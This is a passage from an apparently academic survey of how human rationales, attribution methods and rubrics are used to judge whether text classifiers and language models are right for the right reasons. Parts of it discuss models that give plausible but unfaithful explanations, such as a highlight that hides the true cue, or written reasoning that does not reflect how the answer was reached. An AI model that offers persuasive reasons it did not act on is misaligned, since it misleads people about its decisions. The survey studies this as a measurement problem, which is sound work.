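Carton and colleagues also randomly deleted a growing share of each rationale. In the film reviews, the review snippets and the Wikipedia comments, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness fell fast. This suggests that the rationales contain several words that are each enough on their own, as in Anna and Ben's sentence. In e-SNLI and the questions about a passage, the pattern was mostly the reverse, which suggests that the marked words work only in combination.

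*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) raises doubts about what sufficiency measures. Kamp and colleagues expected models to do best on texts with highly sufficient rationales, but found the opposite for most of their models. They conclude that the measure mainly captures the influence of the unmarked words. However, part of the pattern follows from how they calculate the score, which is the model's confidence in the correct label given the full text minus its confidence given only the marked words. A large difference indicates low sufficiency, and a text can get one only if the model was already fairly confident of the correct label from the full text.

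### Training models on the marked words

Another check is to train a model to rely on the marked words and see whether it improves. In a common version, training penalises both wrong labels and attention weights that differ from the human marks, though Ross and colleagues penalised input gradients instead. Results have been mixed for years. Kamp and colleagues tried it with four small models on 14 versions of their tasks, and each model improved on average in only six to eight of them. In the best case, BERT's F1 score for recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics rose by 14%.

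Even when a model improves, it may not be relying on the words people marked. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a sentiment classifier to focus its final-layer attention on the marked words. They then measured how often a marked word ranked above an unmarked one. The figure rose from 36% to 79% when words were ranked by final-layer attention, but stayed at 58% when they were ranked by DecompX, an attribution method that traces influence through all the layers. The training apparently changed little besides the final-layer attention.

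Ferreira and colleagues were able to force a broader change, which raised the DecompX figure to 77%. But the classifier then did worse on reviews from other sources, with F1 falling from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp and from 83.9 to 81.4 on Amazon. This is only limited evidence against human rationales, because nobody had marked these words as reasons. The researchers derived them from people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was. They also tested only one model and one task.

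*BERT, are you paying attention?* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared human rationales with random words, which none of this earlier work had done. It covered sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text is for or against something). For each training text, the researchers picked as many random words as the annotators had marked, avoiding the marked ones where possible. Training attention towards these random words often helped BERT and its relative DeBERTa about as much as training it towards the human rationales.

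The researchers suspected that any extra target acts as noise and stops a model from memorising its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that models could fit them only by memorising. The ordinary models began to memorise after 70 to 100 training steps. The models with an attention target did not, whether the target was human or random. So if training on rationales improves accuracy, that is weak evidence that the rationales are good.

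### Planted punctuation

Human rationales did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and altered a quarter, half or three quarters of them. They changed full stops and question marks to exclamation marks in positive reviews, and full stops and exclamation marks to question marks in negative ones. They tested the models on reviews with the same cue, on unaltered reviews, and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive ones had question marks. A model that relies only on the punctuation gets every reversed review wrong.

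The table shows F1 scores. The researchers tried five ways of measuring the gap between a model's attention and its target. For each model, the table shows results from the measure that gave human rationales their clearest lead on reversed reviews.

| Altered training reviews | Attention target | BERT, reversed cue | BERT, unaltered | DeBERTa, reversed cue | DeBERTa, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
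| 25% | None | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 25% | Random words | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 25% | Human rationales | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 50% | None | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Random words | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 50% | Human rationales | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 75% | None | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 75% | Random words | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 75% | Human rationales | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

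The gain was clearest when BERT was trained with 75% altered reviews and tested on unaltered ones, where it scored 0.83 with human rationales and 0.57 with random words. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so the human rationales must have done more than draw attention away from it, evidently by pointing to words that carry the sentiment. Even with human rationales, BERT still got nearly every reversed review wrong in the two harder conditions. The advantage also depended on the method, since DeBERTa scored the same with human rationales and random words under one of the other four methods.

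The experiment compares human rationales with words that people mostly chose not to mark, so it supports the modest claim that marked words are better evidence than unmarked ones. To test whether one annotator's choices are better than another's, researchers would have to train a separate model on each annotator's marks, and the models might do equally well.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked the models with SHAP, an attribution method that estimates how much each word contributes to the output. Models whose attention matched the human rationales more closely did not have SHAP explanations that matched them more closely. On ordinary data, this could mean that the training barely changed how the models decide. That doesn't account for the result with the planted cue, where the models' answers changed but the SHAP explanations did not reflect the change. In that case, the answers are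 better evidence of the training's effect than the SHAP scores are.

### Usefulness and correctness

If good explanations are the ones that help a model, researchers could score human explanations by how much they help. Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, propose this as an objective measure for written explanations. Their score, TREU, adds two differences in accuracy:

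TREU = (accuracy when trained and tested with explanations − accuracy without any) + (accuracy when only tested with explanations − accuracy without any)

They applied it to five datasets. In ECQA and the two versions of CoS-E, people explain answers to commonsense questions, and in ComVE they explain why a sentence goes against common sense. The table gives the results for the language model T5. The last column is calculated from the definition and shows what the score would be if explanations raised accuracy to 100% in both conditions.

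| Dataset | Accuracy without explanations | TREU | Highest possible TREU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.856 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 0.608 | 0.197 | 0.784 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 0.695 | 0.133 | 0.610 |
| e-SNLI | 0.907 | −0.157 | 0.186 |
| ComVE | 0.880 | −0.284 | 0.240 |

A second model, BART, gave the same ranking, which Yao and colleagues take as evidence that the score is reliable. But the ranking nearly matches the order of difficulty, and a model that already gets 91% of answers right has little to gain from any explanation. Comparing ECQA with CoS-E v1.11 is fairer because both explain the same collection of questions, and ECQA's explanations clearly helped more.

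Even a fair measure of how useful explanations are would not measure whether they are correct. ECQA's explanations discuss every answer option and average 64 tokens, compared with 9 for CoS-E v1.11. Given these explanations, a trained T5 gets 98.9% of answers right, probably because they nearly reveal the answer. The note "because the answer is B" would be at least as useful to a trained model, though it gives no reason.

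Correct explanations can also lower a model's accuracy. On neutral pairs in e-SNLI, accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points when models were given explanations without having been trained on any. Yao and colleagues suspect the cause was negation, which people naturally use to explain why one sentence does not follow from another. After training with explanations, the same kind of model reached 98.1% on e-SNLI overall, although the explanations were no more correct than before. Yao and colleagues warn that a higher score does not necessarily mean that people would judge the explanations to be better.

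### Wrong reasons are easier to establish than right ones

Researchers can show that a model has a bad reason without collecting any rationales. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the models relied on three shortcuts:

- **Word overlap:** a sentence implies any sentence made of the same words. By this rule, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
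- **Subsequence:** a sentence implies any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The doctor near the actor danced" implies "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it. By this rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

In MNLI, the training dataset, 2,158 examples fit the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. McCoy and colleagues built a new test set, HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs, half of which break the rules. The four models they tested were almost always right when a rule gave the correct answer. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. HANS is still difficult for small models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language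 Models* (2026), the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 52.3% on the whole set.

Comparing rationales could easily have missed this failure. In a pair like the one about the doctor and the actor, nearly every word matters, so an annotator might mark them all. A model that only checks for word overlap also relies on all of them and would get a high token-F1. Its mistake is ignoring word order, which a set of marked words does not record.

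Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model gets its answers for good reasons. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, and most of the models then did very well. But when the added examples left out passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, BERT got every sentence of that kind wrong in testing. It had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that passive sentences never imply the second sentence.

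Researchers can show that a model relies on a bad cue by changing the cue, keeping the correct label the same, and finding that the prediction changes with the cue. Showing that one set of words is the right reason is harder. They would have to rule out every other set, and often they can't, because other sets are also sufficient. For example, "dull" and "awful" may each pass a sufficiency test. One model may be slightly more confident given "dull" and another given "awful", but neither result makes the other word a worse reason.

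Combining sufficiency with comprehensiveness doesn't solve this. A rationale that contains the entire text gets a perfect corrected score on both, so evaluators also need to penalize length. The best rationale contains both "dull" and "awful" if the penalty is light, but only one of them if it is heavy, and either word works about equally well. Evaluators have to choose the penalty, and their choice depends on whether they want the rationale to include all the evidence or just enough to support the prediction.

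These tests can still eliminate bad rationales, but a majority vote among those that pass would measure popularity.

### Is "irrelevant" also a matter of opinion?

Calling a cue irrelevant is arguably itself a judgement. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined why 287 papers treated some correlations as spurious. Papers could give several reasons, and the most common were that the correlation would not hold in new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), could cause harm (28%) or was one a person would not use (18%). Only 4% relied on the standard statistical definition, that the correlation is not causal.

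Criteria for calling a correlation spurious can conflict. In an example from Bell and Wang, high tides coincide with bright nights because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation isn't causal, but it is stable and would help someone predict the tides. Formal definitions don't remove the problem. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Such an attribute does predict the label in the training data, so somebody must decide which other data to test it on.

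The objection is right, but a test like HANS requires a much easier judgement than choosing a gold rationale does. The researchers only had to know whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor", which is a question about the label of a new text. They also avoided the disputed boundary between "neutral" and "contradiction" by merging the two. Three linguists who had not seen HANS got 97% of a sample right. Crowdworkers got only 76%, but they were about equally accurate whether or not the first sentence implied the second, so they were probably not using the models' shortcuts.

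The cue also doesn't have to be completely irrelevant. An exclamation mark may be weak evidence that a reviewer liked a film. The reversed test only requires that a glowing review stay positive when its full stops become question marks, and few people would deny that it would.

The judgement is harder when an edit changes more than punctuation. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to check that removing a cue had not changed the relation between two sentences. If the checker is wrong, a model may change its prediction for a good reason and still appear to rely on a shortcut. For hate speech, even a perfect checker might not be enough. Suppose researchers replace a minority's name in an insulting post with a majority's, and the classifier no longer labels the post hateful. Some people would say the classifier relied on an irrelevant word, while others, who think hate speech depends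 on who the target is, would say the correct label changed too.

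## Attempts to measure the model's own reasons

Researchers with access to a model can inspect every number inside it, but whether it relied on the word "dull" can still depend on which meaning of "relied on" is used. Attribution methods score words by their influence, and different methods measure different kinds of reliance.

### How attribution methods score a word

Attention-based methods treat a word as important if the model gives it large attention weights. In each layer, a model such as BERT updates its representation of every word by mixing in information from the other words, and the attention weights set the proportions. However, a weight only shows how much information the model takes from a word in that layer, and later layers may not use that information.

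Gradient-based methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. Gradient × input multiplies this sensitivity by the numbers themselves. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, moves in small steps towards the actual text, and adds up the gradients along the way. Its scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline.

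Among removal-based methods, occlusion removes one word at a time, while LIME and SHAP remove many different combinations of words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies occlusion to models that write text, and measures the effect of each removal as the change in the probability of a generated word.

A toy model shows how these methods can differ. It gives a review a negativity score of 1 if the review contains at least one of the words "dull" and "awful", and 0 if it contains neither. When the words are only partly present, the score rises in proportion to their combined strength until it reaches 1. The review "The plot was dull and the acting awful" contains both words, so it scores 1.

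| Method | What happens | "dull" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The score is at its maximum, so a slight change has no effect | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | If either word goes, the other keeps the score at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | The score rises only in the first half of the path from the baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | Whichever word comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, averaged over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

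None of these methods is wrong. Occlusion shows that the model did not need either word, and SHAP shares the credit between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, argues that every method depends on assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. It concludes that asking which of two methods is correct is usually the wrong question.

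Some answers are still better than others. All four methods give "plot" a score of 0, and a method that gave it a high score would be wrong about this model. Some questions also require a particular method. For example, deleting the word "Posting" and running the model again shows whether the prediction would stay the same without it.

### Different methods, different words

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six explanation methods to the same predictions. For a model that sorted news texts by topic, they compared the 11 words that each method scored highest, about a quarter of an average text. Gradient and gradient × input, one of the more similar pairs, shared 61% of these words. Two random selections would share about 25%, so the methods clearly detect something in common, but even this pair differed on about four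 of the 11 words.

When a word also had to have the same rank in both lists, agreement was mostly below 10%. This measure is very strict. Moving the first word of a list to the end changes every word's rank, so agreement with the original list is 0.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work, and 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations. In a separate online study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

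*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) found a different pattern with a newer model, DistilBERT, on the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, while pairs involving Integrated Gradients or gradient × input agreed least. So methods that agree on one model and task may not agree on another. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) suggests that methods disagree partly because they favour different classes of words.

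With current language models, attribution methods can also pick out things that nobody would call a reason. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle applied two gradient-based methods to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The highest-scoring item was often a marker for the beginning of the text. The models need this marker to process their input, so its influence may well be real, but it is not evidence for any label.

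### How k changes the score

The choice of k, the number of top-scoring words that evaluators keep, can decide which method looks better. Suppose an annotator marks "dull" and "awful". Method A ranks the words "dull", "plot", "acting", "awful", while method B ranks them "acting", "dull", "awful", "plot". Method A matches more of the annotator's words when k is 1, but method B matches more when k is 3.

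| k | Token-F1, method A | Token-F1, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Method A scores higher at k = 1, method B scores higher at k = 3, and they tie at the other two values, even though the rankings and the annotator's marks stay the same.

Kamp and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. At small values of k, removal-based methods matched human rationales better than gradient-based ones, which needed a larger k to do about as well. They therefore propose choosing k separately for each text and method by keeping every word that scores above both of its neighbours and above the text's average. This rule selected an average of 4.5 words for SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, compared with the roughly four that people had marked.

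The rule doesn't need human annotations, which is an advantage when the aim is to compare a model with people. But it selects only words that score higher than the words next to them, so it can never select two adjacent words. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that people often mark whole phrases, so their rule is also a convention that affects how closely the model's words match people's.

### What highlighted words suggest to readers

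Some models select words from the input and then predict the label from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that this design does not settle which words the prediction is based on, because readers take a highlight to mean more than that one component passed those words to another.

People explain behaviour partly by its causes and partly by intentions, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". When they see highlighted words in a review, they tend to imagine that the model had a similar intention. They may think the model summarised the review before judging it, or judged it first and then looked for evidence, when it may have done neither.

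In one of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary examples, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it was so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative because "Iran" is associated with negative reviews in its training data. If the review had said "Hawaii", the label would have been positive. But the component that selects the rationale has learned to imitate human rationales, and people would not give "Iran" as a reason. It therefore passes on only "disappointed", which leads the second component to predict "negative".

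The highlight is faithful in the usual technical sense, since the second component received no other word. It could also perfectly match a human rationale for "negative". But anyone who took "disappointed" as the reason for the label would be misled, because the first component had in effect already determined the label.

The positions of the selected words can also reveal the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg took three select-then-predict models that sorted news into four topics, and trained another classifier to guess their decisions from the positions alone. It was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. As they point out, this doesn't prove that the models used the positions. The pattern could have another cause, since human annotators also mark different amounts of text for different labels.

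Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to be faithful, meaning that they accurately describe the causes of a decision, and they also want the model to behave as readers will assume when they see the explanation. They propose that a model should predict from the full text, then highlight some words, and then check that those words alone lead to the same prediction. Readers could then correctly take the highlighted words as supporting evidence for a decision already made.

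This arrangement is more honest, but many sets of words could pass the check. In the Iran example, "disappointed" alone might still produce "negative", so the model could display that word while "Iran" still determined its decision. Under the proposal, whether an explanation is good also depends partly on its audience. Jacovi and Goldberg say that readers' expectations vary with the task and purpose, so the same highlight could inform one reader and mislead another.

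### What a low or high match means

A low match with human rationales can come from a bad model, a bad attribution method or a different but sound route to the answer, and further tests can help distinguish these causes. For example, if an annotator marks only "awful" and an attribution method reports "plot", researchers could replace "plot" with "story" in many reviews. If the predictions often change, the problem is in the model, and if they hardly ever change, it is more likely in the attribution method.

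If the method instead reports "dull", showing another reader that word and asking them for the label would at least confirm that it is a good reason.

A high match is just as hard to interpret, because the model in the Iran example would get a perfect score for a reason that did not cause its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausible explanations an ethical issue, because it rewards a model for persuading people even when the model is wrong.

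### When language models state their reasons

Researchers can now ask a language model which words its answer was based on. Brandl and Eberle did this for film reviews, news articles about forced labour, and claims about climate change. On the climate claims, the three human annotators were not very consistent, agreeing with each other at an average kappa of 0.36. The models agreed even less with the annotators' combined marks, at 0.24 for Gemma 3 and 0.12 to 0.18 for the other three.

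Gemma 3 matched people best overall, but it was poor at recognising two of the four signs of forced labour, with F1 scores of 0.25 and 0.37. The researchers compared rationales only where a model had answered correctly, so a model can choose words much as people do in those cases and still often get the label wrong.

In the forced labour articles, people tended to mark personal stories, such as a passage beginning "One year I was pregnant", while models marked more figures, places and organisations. The measured differences in language were modest. Either kind of passage could be good evidence, so some of the mismatch may again come from different but sound reasons for the same answer.

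Brandl and Eberle also masked words and measured how quickly the models lost confidence in their answers. Confidence fell faster when they masked the models' own highlights than when they masked the words that attribution methods ranked highest. However, they had ordered the highlighted words by searching for those whose removal would affect the model most, and they did not use this search for the attribution methods. Masking the highlights in random order had a weaker effect. The comparison with human rationales is fairer because the same search ordered both sets of words, and the models' highlights were at least as influential as the human rationales.

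This still doesn't show that the models had any insight into their own decisions. Any competent reader would guess, usually correctly, that "awful" influenced a negative label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate information about how it reached that answer.

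In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked language models to highlight the passages of Wikipedia articles that were relevant to a search query, and compared them with passages that people had highlighted. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B highlighted more than half of the article 81% of the time. Highlighting more text raises recall, and a model that highlighted everything would have perfect recall. GPT-4.1-mini did better, but its recall varied from 0.67 to 0.81 depending on which six examples were in the prompt, while F1 stayed between 0.64 and 0.67.

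Saha and colleagues present this as a test of whether models are right for the right reasons, but the highlights may not be the models' reasons. They asked for relevance judgements in a separate prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini judged only 61% of these relevant articles to be relevant. In many cases, then, it was finding support for a judgement it had not made, like annotators who explain a label a researcher gave them.

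In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang argues that a model shouldn't be credited with one achievement on the evidence for another. Accurate predictions and plausible rationales don't show that the rationales identify what produced the decision, because a model could predict well and write persuasive rationales without identifying it.

Wang writes about models that explain human decisions, but the argument also applies to models that explain their own decisions. One test would be to give a second model only the text and the first model's answer, and ask it to justify the answer. If people found the second model's reasons as convincing as the first's, convincing reasons would not be evidence that the first model had reported its actual reasons. Wang also asks researchers to state exactly what an explanation is meant to be right about, since attention to a word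 and a preference for one outcome need different tests.

To test whether written reasons are faithful, researchers can insert a word that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. They can also alter the written reasoning, or train the model to forget what a step says, and see whether the answer changes. Sun describes an experiment that trained three models to do better on one test at a time. Models that improved on one test that altered the text often did not improve on another, while training on the forgetting test brought more consistent gains. Like attribution methods, these tests apparently measure different things.

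Sun's thesis also found that faithfulness and plausibility don't always improve together. Training on some tests made the written reasoning visibly more consistent with the answer, but training on others changed little that a reader would notice. In another experiment, models explained why they were uncertain about a factual claim. Of two new methods, one produced more faithful explanations and the other produced ones that people rated as more helpful. Explanations from both methods were more faithful than those from ordinary prompting, and people generally preferred them. Faithfulness and plausibility can therefore improve together, but they need to be measured separately.

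### Grading written reasoning against expert criteria

Many recent evaluations grade a model's written reasoning against a rubric, or list of criteria. In *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague or how to treat a friend's feelings. Each criterion covers one point good reasoning should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. One expert wrote each rubric, a second could edit it, and the research team then reviewed it.

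Experts agree fairly well on whether an answer meets a given criterion. Kappa was 0.75 in *MoReBench* and 0.59 in *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, reports 0.64 between attorneys for one set of legal research questions. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) concludes from strong agreement between experts that its rubrics are "objective and unambiguous to human experts".

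That conclusion holds only for applying the rubric. Two philosophers can agree that an answer mentions a broken promise but disagree about whether the promise matters or how many points mentioning it deserves. Graders who share a rubric don't have to settle these questions, because the rubric's author already has.

Agreement on criteria also doesn't guarantee agreement on overall quality. *SoK* cites a study of legal work in which the rank correlation for attorneys was 0.91 when they compared answers in pairs but 0.15 when they scored them with rubrics. The researchers had created answers at three levels of quality, which probably made the comparisons easier. Still, the rubrics seem to have missed much of what the attorneys recognised as better work.

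Some projects try harder to agree on the criteria first. For *LexRubric* (2026), legal experts set common standards for eight recurring matters, such as how to respond when the facts are uncertain, and then added criteria for each question. Three experts worked on each question in turn. This reduces any one person's influence, but because it produces a single agreed list, it doesn't show how much independent lists would have differed.

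*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines disagreement among physicians who judged whether chatbots' medical answers met 34 agreed criteria. About 94% of the cases had only two graders, and no physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish one-off mistakes from stable differences of opinion.

*MoReBench* tested its rubrics on arguments written by experts. For each of 30 dilemmas, experts argued for opposite conclusions in about 500 words, aiming for high quality. The two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which suggests that the rubrics do not favour either conclusion. But even good expert arguments fell well short of full marks, perhaps because the experts lacked space or left out points that only the rubric writers considered essential.

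Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that *MoReBench*'s rubrics made models look worse than they are. They asked models to write rubrics for the same dilemmas instead of answering them. The rubrics by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84% to 89% of the human criteria by weight, while the models' ordinary answers had scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke *MoReBench*'s rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics to follow the rule raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

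Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, the model rubrics contained a total of 5,748 considerations that the human rubrics lacked, and the human rubrics contained 2,542 that the model rubrics lacked. Zhu and Lazar see this as a sign of how many considerations a moral problem can involve. A similar problem arises with redundant words in a film review, where if an annotator marks only one good reason, the other good reasons look like mistakes.

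The evidence for the models' ability is weaker. The small Llama 3.1 8B covered 86% of the human criteria, about the same as the far larger models, so perhaps any long list of common moral considerations would score well. The result also depends on another language model's judgment of whether the points matched. It would help to have a second philosopher write an independent rubric for each dilemma. If that rubric covered only 70% of the first, a model that missed 30% would not necessarily be reasoning poorly.

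Choosing and weighting the criteria therefore again requires deciding whose reasons count. More than half of *MoReBench*'s experts were from the United States and about three quarters were men, although nobody has shown that this affected the rubrics. A smaller companion dataset of 150 examples partly avoids the problem by asking for reasoning within one of five moral theories, such as Kant's. People who reject the theory can still judge whether the reasoning follows it.

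Grading with language models still depends on experts. In *PRBench*, two of the model graders agreed with experts as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.60), but the models were applying the experts' criteria. Namazov and colleagues gave models the broader question of whether a rationale was enough to justify a legal finding, and found that the models agreed only weakly with the study's expert and often disagreed with each other about the same document.

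Grading a model's written reasoning also doesn't show whether that reasoning produced the answer. For some commercial models, *MoReBench* grades a summary of the reasoning because the full text is not available. A perfect score would show that the summary contains good reasons, but not that the model acted on them.

### Computer-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check the reasons as well as the answer. When a proof is written in a language such as Lean, a program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. The outcome doesn't depend on who runs the program or what they value. A proof that omits a necessary case fails, even if many mathematicians find it convincing.

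Two very different proofs of the same theorem can both pass, because each is checked against a set of rules. Nobody has to choose a gold proof or take a vote, and a new proof isn't penalized for using different steps from the published one. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether "dull" and "awful" make a review negative, or whether a broken promise outweighs a friend's feelings.

A checked proof establishes its theorem even if the model guessed or copied the idea, so readers don't need to know how the model found it. But a highlighted word in a film review doesn't show that a classifier's label is correct, and people who want to predict how the classifier will treat the next review still need to know what it relied on.

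People have to choose the axioms and make sure that the formal statement expresses what they meant. They can also disagree about which of two valid proofs better explains why the theorem is true, and a proof checker can't settle that.

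## Scoring methods that keep the disagreement

To score a model's rationale, an evaluator has to compare it with one that a person marked in the text. When several people have marked the same text, the evaluator needs a rule for using all their marks.

Suppose three annotators call "The plot was dull and the acting awful" negative. One marks only "dull", another marks "dull" and "awful", and the last marks "plot" and "awful". Model 1 relies on "dull" and "awful", and model 2 relies on "plot", "dull" and "awful". The table shows each model's token-F1 under six rules.

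| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: keep words that more than half marked (dull, awful) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Union: keep words that anyone marked (plot, dull, awful) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Graded weights: weight each word by the share who marked it | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Best match: compare with the closest annotator | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average: compare with each annotator and take the mean | 0.72 | 0.70 |
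| Separate groups: the two annotators who marked "dull" / the one who did not | 0.83 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.80 |

For the average, model 1 scores 0.67, 1 and 0.5 against the three people, and model 2 scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The graded rule produces a soft rationale, in which "plot" has a weight of 1/3 and "dull" and "awful" have 2/3 each. *Evaluating Classification Systems Against Soft Labels with Fuzzy Precision and Recall* (2023) extends precision and recall to graded labels using fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership. The usual fuzzy overlap takes the smaller of the model's and the annotators' weights for each word and adds these up. Model 1's overlap with the annotators is therefore 4/3, and its score is 2 × 4/3 / (2 + 5/3) = 0.73.

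Model 2 scores higher under the union rule, and model 1 scores higher under the other rules that give a single score. If the two annotators who marked "dull" belong to one group and the third annotator belongs to another, each model is better for one group. Model 2 then leads 0.73 to 0.67 when the two groups have equal weight, but model 1 leads when the three annotators have equal weight.

### The value judgement in each rule

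*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats merging annotators' labels as a form of voting, and *Beyond Consensus* calls it a normative choice rather than a purely technical one. The same is true of merging the words annotators mark.

The majority rule gives no weight to a reason that most annotators left out, however good it is. This is reasonable if most disagreement comes from mistakes. The union rule counts every word that any annotator marked, so a word one person marked by mistake counts as much as a word everybody marked. It also favours models that mark many words.

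Best match accepts any one annotator's reasons. This suits texts with redundant evidence, because a model that relies on "awful" gets a full score as long as Ben marked that word, even if Anna marked only "dull". But a model can also get a full score by matching a careless annotator, which becomes easier with more annotators.

Averaging weights all annotators equally but penalises the model for redundancy. Against Anna and Ben, the model that relies on "awful" would average 0.5. The highest possible average can also be well below 1. For the three annotators above, no set of words averages more than 0.72, so model 1 has the highest possible score.

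Graded weights treat popularity as importance. Twice as many people marked "dull" as "plot", but that doesn't make "dull" twice as good a reason. Scoring each group separately avoids merging them, but somebody has to decide which groups to report and what to do when a model is better for one group and worse for another.

### The same marks under different rules

The choice of rule also has large effects on real annotations. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, used 154 answers by language models, in each of which about 11 people had marked hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. The marks identify errors rather than reasons, but the scoring problem is the same. They treated one person's marks as if a model had produced them, and scored them against either the majority or the union of the others' marks.

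| Measure | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for exactly matching passages | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| F1 for characters | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| IoU for characters | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Three of these measures fell when the standard became broader, but Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov proposed, rose sharply. It counts a predicted passage as correct if it lies entirely inside a marked one, and a marked passage as found if it contains at least one predicted passage. This is meant to avoid penalizing someone who marks "awful" where another person marked "the acting awful". Such nesting accounted for 22% of the pairs of annotations that differed. But the measure also gives a perfect score for marking a single character inside each passage, even though those characters made up only 3% of the marked text in their data.

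Measures with the same name can use different rules. Two recent competitions asked teams to find hallucinations and scored the teams partly by IoU. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports that the 2025 competition calculated IoU using the characters that more than half of the annotators had marked. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the newer competition that uses every character that any annotator had marked. IoU scores from the two competitions would therefore not be comparable, even on the same texts.

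Both competitions also measured the correlation between a system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it. Vázquez and colleagues say this rewards well-calibrated confidence, but they use Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. For the sentence about the plot, a model could give "dull" and "awful" a probability of 2%, "plot" 1% and everything else 0. Its correlation with the annotators' shares would be 1, even though two thirds of the three annotators marked "dull".

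Such choices are more likely to reorder a ranking when the models' scores are close. *Whose Gold?* (2026) replaced crowdworkers with experts on a leaderboard of six models. The models' win rates changed by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, and the order stayed the same. But at least one model changed places in 28% of resamples of the test items. Longer leaderboards usually have smaller gaps between models, so their order would be more likely to change.

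### Training and testing on graded rationales

Muscato and colleagues conducted the most direct study of these rules for rationales, using the hate speech datasets HateXplain (English) and HateBRXplain (Portuguese). They trained BERT-type models with two existing methods. SRA trains a model to predict the label and match its attention to the annotators' marks at the same time. MRP trains a model first to predict hidden parts of the rationale and then to predict the label.

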